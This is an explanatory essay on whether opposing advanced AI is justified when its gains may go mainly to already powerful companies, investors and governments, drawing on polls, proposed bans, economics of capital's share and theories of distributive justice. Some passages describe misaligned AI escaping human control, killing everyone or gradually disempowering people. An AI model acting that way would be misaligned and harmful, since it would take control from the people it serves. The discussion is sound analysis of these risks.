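# Can opposition to advanced AI be justified if its main benefits would go to the already powerful?

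## The question and the argument in outline

Some people oppose building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because they expect most of the benefit to go to companies, investors and governments that are already powerful. Whether that is a good reason matters in ordinary decisions. Suppose an engineer has a job offer from a frontier AI company, one of the few firms that build the most capable systems, and a voter must decide whether to back a moratorium on the data centers those systems run on. Both expect the gains to go mostly to the owners, and neither has a say in how the owners divide them. Each must decide whether the expected division is a reason to turn down the job or back the moratorium.

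People faced both choices in late 2026. Anthropic's stock market listing produced hundreds of millionaires, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026), so an engineer who joins such a company may share in the gains that trouble her. In the United States, voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local contests over data centers on November 3, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones.

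Many Americans expect AI to benefit mainly the already powerful. *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 1,533 American workers for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, found that 51% thought AI in the workplace would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives, while 6% thought most or all of the benefit would go to workers. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 64% of Americans thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains for everyone. Americans are more hopeful about growth than about jobs. In an October poll described in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026), respondents who agreed that AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who disagreed by 10 points, but those who doubted that it would create jobs led by about 30. These polls measure what people expect, and whether those expectations are right is contested.

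### Advanced AI, its builders and alignment

Advanced AI means AI at or beyond today's frontier, up to superintelligence, which would outperform people at nearly all mental work. Developers train such a system instead of writing rules for its behavior. They repeatedly adjust a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers, until it scores well on chosen tasks. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) stresses that nobody can reliably predict what the resulting systems will do, or yet read their inner workings.

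Few companies are building advanced AI. Aguirre names DeepMind (now part of Google), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies founded to create artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that combines autonomy, breadth and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. Meta and Microsoft have adopted much the same aim. According to Aguirre, a company could capture a significant part of the world's annual output of about $100 trillion by automating work that employers now pay people to do.

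Incumbents are the companies, investors and governments that already hold large wealth or power when advanced AI arrives. They include chip manufacturers, early shareholders and defense ministries as well as AI companies. Capture means that incumbents take most of a benefit. The benefit may be income, such as profits and rising share prices; access, as when a company keeps its best model for its own use; or control, meaning the power to choose what the systems do and for whom.

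Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Solving it would prevent one kind of disaster, in which a capable system pursues some other goal and people cannot stop it, but it would not settle whose intentions count. A system that served a single owner against everybody else would be well aligned, which is why Aguirre holds that many of the risks he lists would remain after engineers solved the technical problem.

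### The argument from capture

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Incumbents would take the main benefits of advanced AI.
2. That makes building it unjust, or too risky for what other people would get, or a threat to their freedom.
3. Opposing it would leave those other people better off than not opposing it.
4. No alternative, such as building it more safely or sharing the gains, would do better for them.

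The conclusion is that there is good reason to oppose building advanced AI.

The first premise is a forecast, the second is a moral judgment, and the other two compare courses of action. Someone who accepts the first two can still reject the conclusion because they doubt one of the other two. The voter may find the division of gains outrageous but believe that a moratorium would only move construction abroad. The engineer may believe that the company would fill her place within a week, or she may accept the safer-builder argument, the view that careful people should build advanced AI because others will otherwise build it less safely.

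The argument depends on which outcomes are compared, as some invented figures show. Suppose that unrestricted development would make a low-paid worker $1,000 a year better off and an investor $1 million. A halt would deprive the worker of her $1,000, so if only money matters, premise 3 is false in her case, even though the investor would gain far more. Suppose instead that with development she would lose a job paying $30,000 a year but save $1,000 a year through cheaper goods. A halt would then leave her $29,000 a year better off, and premise 3 would hold. But if a tax on the owners could replace her lost pay and she kept the $1,000, she would be better off with the tax than with a halt. Premise 4 would then fail if the tax was a real prospect, and much of the dispute over the argument is about whether it is.

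Opponents of AI rely on different versions of premise 2, often without separating them.

On the injustice version of the argument, the division of benefits is wrong in itself, because the owners take far more than their fair share, even if nobody ends up poorer. On the risk version, the problem is that people who would gain little from advanced AI would still bear its dangers, whereas people accept danger from cars and power stations partly because they benefit from them.

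The freedom version of the argument is about who has control. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes one way control could become concentrated. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work better and pay more tax. If AI did the work and a few AI companies supplied most of the revenue, that reason would weaken. A small group could come to make all the important decisions about the future, and everyone else would depend on its discretion. Philosophers call it domination when some people have the power to interfere with others at will, and they object to it even when the powerful behave well.

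A concession can answer one version of the argument without answering another. If the owners began to pay every adult $20,000 a year, the injustice complaint would lose much of its force. So would the complaint about risk, since people would get something substantial for the danger they bear. The freedom complaint would remain for as long as the owners could stop the payments when they liked. If engineers instead made the systems perfectly safe, the complaint about risk would disappear, but the other two would be as strong as before. People who oppose AI for different reasons may therefore disagree about whether to accept a concession.

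### Forms of opposition

Opposition covers any act meant to stop, slow or withhold help from AI development. These acts differ in who can carry them out and what happens if they succeed.

| Form | Who carries it out | What happens to AI development if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Personal refusal | One engineer, investor or supplier | It continues, perhaps with a replacement |
| Public criticism | Anyone with an audience | It continues unless the criticism moves others to act |
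| Support for regulation | Voters, campaigners, legislators | It continues under rules |
| Conditional halt | A legislature, or several governments by treaty | It stops until the stated terms hold |
| Permanent ban | A legislature, or several governments by treaty | It stops for good, for the systems the ban covers |

A reason for one of these may not be a reason for another. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) links the November votes in ten states to concern about electricity costs, local control and the rapid spread of AI infrastructure. A voter who fears a higher electricity bill has a sound reason to keep a data center out of her county, but that reason doesn't apply if the company builds it far away. So the results show strong support for an act of opposition but are weak evidence of support for the argument from capture.

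Personal refusal can rest on grounds that could not support a law. In his essay on capability restraint (deliberately slowing or stopping the growth of AI capabilities), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes restraint that one developer can exercise alone from restraint that several exercise together. He suggests that a developer might drop out of the race to ease the pressure on others, or because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else will. An individual engineer could have either motive. If she hopes to ease the pressure, she needs premise 3 or something like it, because her refusal has to change what happens. If she simply wants to avoid complicity, meaning a share of the responsibility for what others do, she may need only the first two premises.

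An engineer who explains her refusal criticizes the company as well as depriving it of a candidate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, evidently thinks such explanations have some effect. Fore reports that he asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down, since a company that hears this five times gets sick of it. Amodei wants to win a contest between AI companies, but an engineer who declined all of them could use the same method against the whole industry.

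The clearest example of a conditional halt is a draft bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws that met a list of terms. One term, which addresses capture, is that the economic gains of AI "will benefit workers, not just the wealthy owners of Big Tech companies", through policies against job displacement and through sharing the companies' wealth with the American people. Other terms cover federal approval of AI products before release, electricity bills, the environment and a local right of veto. The bill does not specify the size of the public's share, and because it would halt only construction and upgrades, companies could keep training models in existing data centers. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push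 bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber.

In September Sanders went further and called for an outright ban on superintelligence, the first prominent American politician to do so, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The new bill, summarized in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had safety rules and a review process in place. Its wide definition of superintelligence covers any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

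The summary does not make the end of the pause depend on who gains. A regulator could end it by approving a safe model whose profits all went to one company's shareholders. An opponent who cares only about how income is divided therefore has reason to prefer the March bill. To support the permanent ban, she would need a further premise, because a ban removes the benefits as well as their capture by the powerful. She might hold that incumbents would break any promise to share once they were strong enough, or that superintelligence is too dangerous whoever owns it. Many people seem to stop short of supporting a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

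### The separate argument from extinction

The argument from capture is easily confused with the argument that advanced AI may escape human control and kill everyone, but either can apply without the other. Suppose a company builds a superintelligence that is perfectly aligned with its owners' wishes, and the owners keep nearly all the proceeds. The argument from capture applies in full, while the extinction argument doesn't apply. Now suppose a public body builds a superintelligence under democratic control and plans to give every person on Earth an equal share of the proceeds, but the system is misaligned. Only the extinction argument applies in this case, because the system might kill everyone even though no small group would capture the benefits.

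The public treats the two worries as at least partly distinct. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 54% of respondents saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The figures were 66% and 40% among Democrats, and 36% and 24% among Republicans.

The best-known refusal of 2026 was based on the extinction argument. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 9, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He gave up his equity to leave (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*), and so forfeited his own share of the gains. But his complaint was about danger and did not mention who would get rich. *Good people refuse to do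 bad things* (Antonin, 2026) presents the resignation as an example to other engineers. An engineer who worried only that the powerful would capture the benefits could resign in the same way, but would be acting on a different argument.

The wording of the moratorium proposal is a small example of how the two can appear separately. The sponsors' March announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), listed "the future of humanity" among the things that harmful AI products threaten. When the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the House version, it replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability" but kept the line about gains for workers and not only for wealthy owners word for word.

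The arguments can also combine in more than one way. The risk version of premise 2 needs some estimate of danger, and the chance of extinction is the largest item that could go into it. The hope of capturing the prize may also make a fatal accident more likely. Coxon told Mills that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", and Aguirre traces much of that pressure to the size of the prize and to each competitor's belief that it would be the best steward of the power. If they are right, a measure that shrank the prize would also reduce the danger. Sanders connects the two themes through the question of who decides. In his office's September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he objected both that companies were losing control of their systems and that a handful of "oligarchs" were deciding humanity's future.

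Carlsmith thinks the case for capability restraint generally gets stronger when other dangers of AI are considered alongside extinction, but he makes an exception for concentrated power. An international regime strict enough to hold back every developer might itself concentrate control over AI in very few hands, and he is unsure whether some kinds of restraint would make that problem better or worse. A voter who worries about both extinction and concentrated power could therefore find that a measure that reduces one danger increases the other.

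## Who would gain from advanced AI

Incumbents could take one benefit of advanced AI while another spreads widely. Suppose an AI system discovers a new drug. The company that holds the patent receives the income. Patients have access if they can afford the drug, and rival manufacturers will probably bring the price down when the patent expires. Whoever runs the system controls whether it works next on a rare disease, a common one or a weapon. Patients might eventually get most of the health benefit without any share of the profit or any say over the system. Premise 1, that incumbents would take the main benefits, therefore needs separate tests for income, access and control.

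### Low profits and great power

A company could capture little income and keep almost no one from using its products, yet still hold a great deal of control. Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe such a future in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. World output grows by 10% a year, from about $110 trillion today to $672 trillion in 2045. By then, four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy, and each has annual revenue of $10 trillion, roughly 15 times that of Walmart or Amazon today. But they compete so fiercely that their profits are only about 1% of revenue, much like those of an American grocery store.

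Each of the four companies then earns $100 billion a year, for a total of $400 billion, or about 0.06% of world output. (If they could charge enough to make a 30% profit, they would keep $12 trillion, or 1.8%.) Customers pay little more than the cost of the electricity and computing, so access is also wide. The investors who paid for the technology do badly, and Goldstein and Salib think wealth might end up more equal than it is today.

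They still call these companies "immensely powerful". Each would run systems that did $10 trillion worth of work a year, and would decide which requests the systems refused and which customers to cut off. A company's profit margin is a poor guide to how much power its owners have over these decisions. Competition would limit that power to some extent, since customers who disliked one company's rules could switch to another. But switching would not help if all four companies had the same rule, if a government imposed one on them, or if a company kept its best system for itself.

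Goldstein and Salib present this as one of many possible futures. They also accept that a company elsewhere in the supply chain, such as a chip manufacturer, might capture the profits that AI companies lose to competition. Thin margins at AI companies alone would therefore not show that incumbents as a whole had captured little income.

### From wages to ownership

Most people live mainly on wages, so the income forecast depends on what happens to labor's share, the part of national income paid to workers. The rest is capital's share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other productive assets. In developed countries, capital's share has historically been between 20% and 40%. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that sufficiently advanced AI would push it toward 100%.

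Rich people save more than poor people and often earn higher returns, so their wealth might be expected to grow until it dwarfed everyone else's. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that this tends to happen unless strong redistribution or a shock such as a major war prevents it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital has always needed workers. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers pile up, each one earns its owner less, while the people who can use them earn more.

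Whether adding machines raises their owners' share of total income can depend on how much the machines need workers. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 machines earn their owners $10 each and workers earn $2,000 in total. The owners receive $1,000, a third of total income. They then double the number of machines. If the machines need workers, each machine's earnings might fall to $4 while total wages rise to $2,800. The owners would receive $800, and their share would drop to 22%. If the machines can largely manage without workers, each might still earn $9 while total wages rise only to $2,150. The owners would receive $1,800, or 46%, and a further doubling would raise their share again.

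Wages rose in both cases. When the labor share falls, owners receive most of the gain, but workers may still be better off than before. Workers may not mind this if they care only about their own living standard, but they will if they care about their position relative to the owners.

Trammell and Patel's main assumption is that AI and robots will eventually be able to do all the work that people do, including building more robots. But a review they cite, of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, found that capital has not been an easy substitute for labor so far, at least in the United States. Their forecast therefore depends on capital replacing labor more easily than it has in the past, and they don't say when that will happen.

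If the break came, the gains would go to people who own the right assets, and ownership is far more unequal than pay. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. According to Trammell and Patel, it is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, usually the family home, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce computers, robots or energy.

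If nearly all income came from capital, incomes would become about as unequal as ownership. Even if everyone owned the same mix of assets, the American income Gini would rise to around 0.75. The highest Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

An early lead would then grow. If one family has $1 million and earns 6% a year, while another has $100,000 and earns 4%, and both reinvest their returns, the richer family's wealth goes from 10 times the other's to about 26 times after 50 years. Trammell and Patel expect such differences in returns to last, partly because the fastest-growing companies often stay private and so are closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. Anthropic's stock market listing goes against this trend by letting small savers buy shares, but only after early investors and employees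 have benefited from years of growth.

The same reasoning applies between countries. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones because imported equipment and methods made their underused workers more productive. When machines can replace those workers, poor countries can no longer catch up this way, and a country's relative income depends mostly on how much capital it already has. Premise 1 may therefore be more plausible for a worker in a poor country than for an American with a pension fund.

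Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that capital's share of income would rise but sees no good reason to expect it to reach 100%. That would happen only if machines could perfectly replace people at every task or capital grew without limit. Owners add machines only while the return, after wear and obsolescence, is high enough to make saving worthwhile, which he puts at 3% to 5% a year. The rapid progress that lets AI replace workers also makes last year's AI obsolete. Suppose a $100 machine brings in $30 a year. If it loses $10 in value each year, the owner makes 20% and buys more machines. If better models make it lose $27 a year, she makes only 3% and may well stop. Capital's share could then settle at 60% or 70%.

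This is a good objection to Trammell and Patel's most extreme conclusion, that whoever was wealthiest at the start would end up owning almost everything. It weakens premise 1 much less, because that premise says only that incumbents would take most of the benefit. A capital share of 70% would probably be enough for that if ownership stayed as concentrated as it is.

People might also go on paying for things that only humans can provide, such as live concerts. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell models a consumer whose satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the quantity of goods that machines provide and L is the quantity that people provide. Machine goods can bring this consumer up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human ones only 1. But prices depend on how much satisfaction one more unit brings, and for machine goods that amount shrinks quickly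 as they become plentiful. With L fixed at 1, human work accounts for about 12% of spending when K is 2, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

A mild preference for human work could in principle keep labor's share of income high, but Trammell doubts that it will. Many other things will also stay scarce, including land, natural beaches and patented products, and their owners will receive part of everyone's spending. Armies and litigants will keep buying more machines to outdo each other. People's time is also limited, so those who spend an evening at a concert will give up whatever impressive entertainment machines can offer by then. Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation are currently less than 0.6% of national output, so they would have to grow enormously to keep labor's share high. Even if they did, a few star performers might earn most of the money.

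Much of this dispute rests on the assumption that the owners will be able to keep what they own. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi lists this among Trammell and Patel's unstated assumptions, along with humans remaining in charge. But a legislature could, for example, tax the new fortunes heavily, and Trammell and Patel say their forecast holds only if governments don't redistribute on a large scale.

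### Governments that no longer need workers

Whether governments would redistribute depends partly on what they need from their citizens. Drago's *The Intelligence Curse* is about the worry that governments would lose their selfish reason to look after people. 80,000 Hours also raises this worry. If AI did most of the work, spending on schools and hospitals would no longer pay for itself, and companies would have no reason to offer good salaries to people whose work they didn't need. Drago's main assumption is that AI is more than 90% likely to be able to outperform people at most economically valuable work within 20 years.

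The argument draws on the "resource curse", the tendency of some governments funded by oil or minerals to neglect their people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent oil money on health care, schools and public jobs. Norway has also used its oil money to support a generous welfare state. Oil revenue evidently weakens one reason for governments to serve their people, but it doesn't determine how they behave.

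Supporters of the theory usually attribute Norway's success to the strong democratic institutions it had before it found oil. In a comment on *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Drago and Rudolf Laine, Simon Lermen replies that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much. He also finds it implausible that AI could become able to do every job without being dangerous in itself.

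Governments already look after many people who bring in little revenue, which is a further difficulty for the theory. Pensioners cost most treasuries far more than they pay in, yet politicians court them because they vote. People who lost their jobs to AI would still be able to vote. The theory is therefore most convincing for dictatorships, and it applies to democracies only if people without economic power would gradually lose their political power too.

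Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over society as AI replaces them. In their scenario, as Jedlička summarizes it in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), AI replaces people first as workers and then as economic decision-makers. AI-generated material comes to dominate culture, and governments come to rely on AI systems so heavily that they can run without much public participation. Each change makes the others easier. The central idea, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), is that people lose the ability to steer a system as they become less important to how it works. They end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (Kulveit and colleagues, quoted in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, 2026).

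The forecast of gradual disempowerment supports the argument from capture less than it may appear to. If institutions stop serving human interests altogether, shareholders and ministers might take most of the benefits for some years and then lose control along with everyone else. Someone who opposes advanced AI because of this forecast may therefore be objecting to a world that no human group controls, which is closer to the worry about losing control of AI than to the worry about who gets rich.

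Jedlička's main criticism is that Kulveit and colleagues assume almost no resistance. Their scenario includes many feedback loops that make the problem worse and none that slow it down, whereas in the past people have organized against technologies that threatened them. The local votes against data centers in November 2026 are a small example of such resistance, though they don't show that it would succeed. Strikes have been one of the most effective ways for ordinary people to resist, and they achieve little when employers no longer need the strikers. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or inevitable, but we can't judge from his historical examples how likely it is.

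### Who is gaining so far

AI companies have large revenues but so far have not made large profits. OpenAI expected to take in more than $13 billion in 2025, and by March 2026 its annualized revenue had passed $25 billion. Goldstein and Salib note that the frontier companies were still running at a significant loss, probably because of heavy spending on research and growth. The companies' owners have gained mostly from the rising value of their shares. In February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, when the public could not yet buy its stock.

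Companies further up the supply chain have found it easier to make profits. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, has kept its margins high. Goldstein and Salib agree that the markets for chip manufacturing, led by TSMC, and for the machines that print the chips, led by ASML, are more concentrated than the market for AI models. They decline to predict how long this will last, because AMD, Intel and Google are trying to win business from Nvidia.

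Use of AI has spread much more widely than ownership. ChatGPT alone had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and many capable models are free. Prices for businesses have also dropped. OpenAI's o3 originally cost $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), while GPT-5, a better model released in August 2025, cost $1.25.

Economists have disagreed about whether this could last. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable models would tend toward natural monopoly, in which one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. Training a frontier model is very expensive, while answering one more question costs very little, so the company with the most customers can spread the cost of training across more of them. Others added that a popular product would collect more data from its users, which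 would improve the product and attract still more users.

Goldstein and Salib reply that training is not so expensive relative to the size of the market. Even a $1 billion training run is modest for a company with revenue of more than $10 billion a year. Imitation is also much cheaper than invention. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $125 million in two years. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, a better model, in 2024. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made this possible, but later imitators don't have to pay for it again.

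Goldstein and Salib argue that user data matters less than it used to. Companies now improve their models largely by training them to solve difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. That training depends more on well-designed problems than on customers.

Much of the imitation comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Goldstein and Salib estimate that these are about six months behind the most advanced models. Competition from them makes it hard for a company to charge high prices for long. Open-weight models also spread some control, because no company can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. But running millions of copies takes data centers full of chips, which few organizations have. A six-month lead may also matter if the leading model can do something dangerous or very profitable that others can't.

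A few organizations still control frontier AI development. Goldstein and Salib name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. Jedlička sees large technology companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia as controlling the leading research, with backing from banks, investors and government agencies. Goldstein and Salib point out that Microsoft does not own or control OpenAI outright, and that the two companies quarrel about as often as they cooperate. They add that Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, before OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Newcomers can therefore displace established companies, but control stays within a small group and the public gains no say.

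Experts take the danger of concentrated power seriously. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study with 272 AI experts in late 2025. The experts answered the same questions over three rounds, and between rounds they saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their answers. They rated the severity of 24 risks from 1 to 5, in the areas they knew about.

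Power centralization scored 3.47, just below the top score of 3.49. On average, the experts estimated an 18% chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual, and an 11% chance if they took practical and affordable precautions. When everyone on the panel chose three main concerns from the full list, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to the 26.8% who included weapons and cyberattacks.

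These figures are weaker evidence for premise 1 than they seem. The experts rated a single item that combined concentrated power with an unfair distribution of benefits, so their ratings don't show whether they were more worried about control or income. An event that killed more than a million people counted as a catastrophe, but so did a financial loss of over $100 billion, which is less than 0.1% of world output. The ratings still show that concern about capture is common among specialists, and the drop from 18% to 11% suggests that they think policy could reduce the danger.

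Premise 1 is best supported where it concerns control of the most capable systems, because a few companies already decide how to build them and who may use them. The control over society as a whole that Drago and Kulveit and colleagues fear is still a forecast. The powerful already capture some of the income, since rising share prices benefit shareholders, but labor's share would collapse only if machines replaced nearly all human work. The evidence on access mostly counts against the premise because it points to cheap and widespread use, although companies could still keep their best systems to themselves. Opponents of AI can therefore cite present facts when they object to concentrated control, but must rely on a prediction to argue that most people will lose their livelihoods.

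## Is an unequal gain a reason to object?

Suppose incumbents do take most of the income from advanced AI. The injustice version of premise 2 holds that this division would be unjust in itself. Whether it would be depends on what makes a distribution good or bad, and philosophers have several theories about that, which lead to different conclusions about the same facts.

Imagine a world of ten people. Nine have a welfare of 10, and the tenth, who owns the AI company, has 100. Advanced AI raises the owner to 1,000. Depending on how the transition goes, the other nine rise to 12, stay at 10 or fall to 8. Welfare here means how well a person's whole life goes, and each extra unit is an equally large benefit to anyone who receives it. An extra $1,000, by contrast, usually does much more for a poor person than for a rich one.

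### Verdicts on the ten people

Utilitarians add up everyone's welfare. The total rises from 190 to 1,108, 1,090 or 1,072, so they count AI as an improvement in all three cases. If the nine each fall from 10 to 8, they lose 18 units in total, while the owner gains 900, which is 50 times as much.

This verdict depends on the owner gaining an enormous amount of welfare. Someone who is already rich might become ten times richer while their welfare rises only from 100 to 110. If the nine fell to 8, the total would then drop to 182, and a utilitarian would object too. People can therefore object to some concentrations of money without valuing equality at all, as long as they believe that more money does little for those who already have plenty.

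Under the American philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. Rawls meant the principle for a society's basic institutions, such as its property law, and he put equal liberties and fair opportunity ahead of it. If today's world is the only alternative, AI passes this test when the nine rise to 12 and fails it when they fall to 8. The case in which they stay at 10 is harder. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) found three answers to such cases in Rawls's book: the more equal outcome is better, the two are equally good, or the less equal one is better. He thought the last was Rawls's real view, since people who didn't know which position they would occupy would have no reason to refuse a gain that made nobody worse off.

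Egalitarians, in the sense used here, think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. The gap between the owner and the rest grows from 90 to about 990 in all three cases, so each is worse in that respect. Hardly anyone cares only about equality, because they would then have no preference between everyone being equally happy and everyone being equally miserable. Most egalitarians also care about total welfare. Parfit calls them strong egalitarians if they would sometimes reject a less equal outcome that was worse for nobody, and moderate egalitarians if they would never do so. A strong egalitarian could reject AI even if the nine rose to 12. A moderate egalitarian would accept it in that case, but could reject it if the nine fell to 8.

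On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Unlike a belief in equality, this view is concerned with each person's own level of welfare, not how it compares with other people's. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the usual formula, which applies a function to each person's welfare and adds up the results to get the value of the outcome. The function always rises with welfare, but it flattens out as welfare increases.

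The priority view doesn't specify which function to use. Two simple choices are the square root of welfare and minus one divided by welfare, both from the "Atkinson" family, which Adler and Treich (2015) treat as standard in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*. With the square root, a small benefit to someone at a welfare level of 10 counts about three times as much as the same benefit to someone at 100. With minus one divided by welfare, it counts 100 times as much.

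| Standard | Before AI | Nine rise to 12 | Nine stay at 10 | Nine fall to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 190 | 1,108 (better) | 1,090 (better) | 1,072 (better) |
| Difference principle: level of the worst off | 10 | 12 (better) | 10 (disputed) | 8 (worse) |
| Equality: gap between the owner and the rest | 90 | 988 (worse) | 990 (worse) | 992 (worse) |
| Priority view with square roots | 38.5 | 62.8 (better) | 60.1 (better) | 57.1 (better) |
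| Priority view with minus one over welfare | −0.910 | −0.751 (better) | −0.901 (better) | −1.126 (worse) |

The two versions of the priority view have opposite implications when the nine fall to 8. With square roots, the nine's scores fall from 3.16 each to 2.83, a combined loss of about 3, while the owner's score rises from 10 to 31.6. The owner's gain would outweigh their loss even if they fell to about 0.6. With minus one over welfare, the owner's score starts at −0.01 and can never rise above zero, so no gain to the owner could make up for a welfare loss of more than 0.11 to each of the others.

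Someone who says she gives priority to the worse off has therefore not yet said whether she would accept this AI transition. Parfit thought that people could only use their judgment to decide how much priority to give. But Nebel and Stefánsson argue in *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution* that modest judgments can have extreme consequences. Suppose Ann is 0.9 units worse off than Bob, and you can either raise her to his level or give him 1 more unit. Helping Ann seems reasonable, even though the total would be 0.1 higher if you helped Bob. But if you would make that choice at every level of welfare, then on the priority view the weight you give to a unit must fall by at least a tenth over every 1.9 units. Even an unlimited gain to Bob would then have limited moral value, and you would have to spare Ann a loss of 8 units rather than give Bob a gain of any size.

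An opponent of AI might welcome that conclusion if Bob is a billionaire, but the priority view's weighting would also rule out a huge gain for nurses and teachers if somewhat poorer people each lost 8 units.

### The levelling-down objection

If the nine would stay at 10, stopping AI deprives the owner of 900 units and benefits nobody. This is levelling down, which means making an outcome more equal by making some people worse off and nobody better off. If the nine would rise to 12, stopping AI also deprives each of them of 2 units.

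Parfit used cases like this against the belief that inequality is bad in itself. If it is, getting rid of it must be good in at least one way, however it happens. The belief therefore implies that if some people are blind, it would be in one way better for everyone else to lose their sight, even though this wouldn't help those who were already blind, and many people find that absurd.

Moderate egalitarians reply that equality is only one value and that they would never favor levelling down on balance. Parfit (2012) later argued that this doesn't answer the objection, because a moral theory can have acceptable implications and still be wrong about what counts as a reason. On a moderate egalitarian's view, there would still be some reason to blind the sighted.

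The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that consequence. He thinks a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are, though he wouldn't blind anybody. He argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that the objection can be resisted. One of his examples is a world in which the worst mass murderers have better lives than the kindest saints. That seems bad even if it is bad for none of them, so perhaps an outcome can be worse in some way without being worse for anyone. Parfit concluded that his own objection had great force but was not decisive.

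Even if Temkin is right, his reply gives opponents of AI little help. To oppose AI when the nine would rise to 12, they would have to think equality valuable enough to justify keeping the poorest people poorer than they would be with AI. Only a strong egalitarian could think that, and people campaigning on behalf of those left out could hardly defend that view to them.

The priority view avoids the levelling-down objection because, on that view, a loss that helps nobody is in no way good. But the view is closer to egalitarianism than this suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem that any ranking based on the priority view can also be written as total welfare minus some measure of inequality. Two people could therefore rank every possible AI transition the same way, one because she cares about the worse off and the other because he dislikes inequality, and still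 disagree about whether levelling down had anything in its favor.

Deontic egalitarians, as Parfit calls them, object to unjust treatment but don't think unequal outcomes are bad in themselves. They have no complaint about an inequality that nobody could have prevented, such as one person being born with more talent than another. But people do decide how AI profits are divided, since legislatures write the tax and patent laws and directors choose whom to pay. A deontic egalitarian can object to those decisions without thinking that anyone should destroy the profits. She objects to a failure to share, however, and halting AI wouldn't correct that.

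Her view may also cover fewer people. Many deontic egalitarians think justice requires equal treatment only within one society, or only among people who work together to produce something. An American warehouse worker might then have a complaint against an American AI company while a farmer in Malawi has none. On the priority view, the farmer probably has the stronger claim, because he is likely to be worse off.

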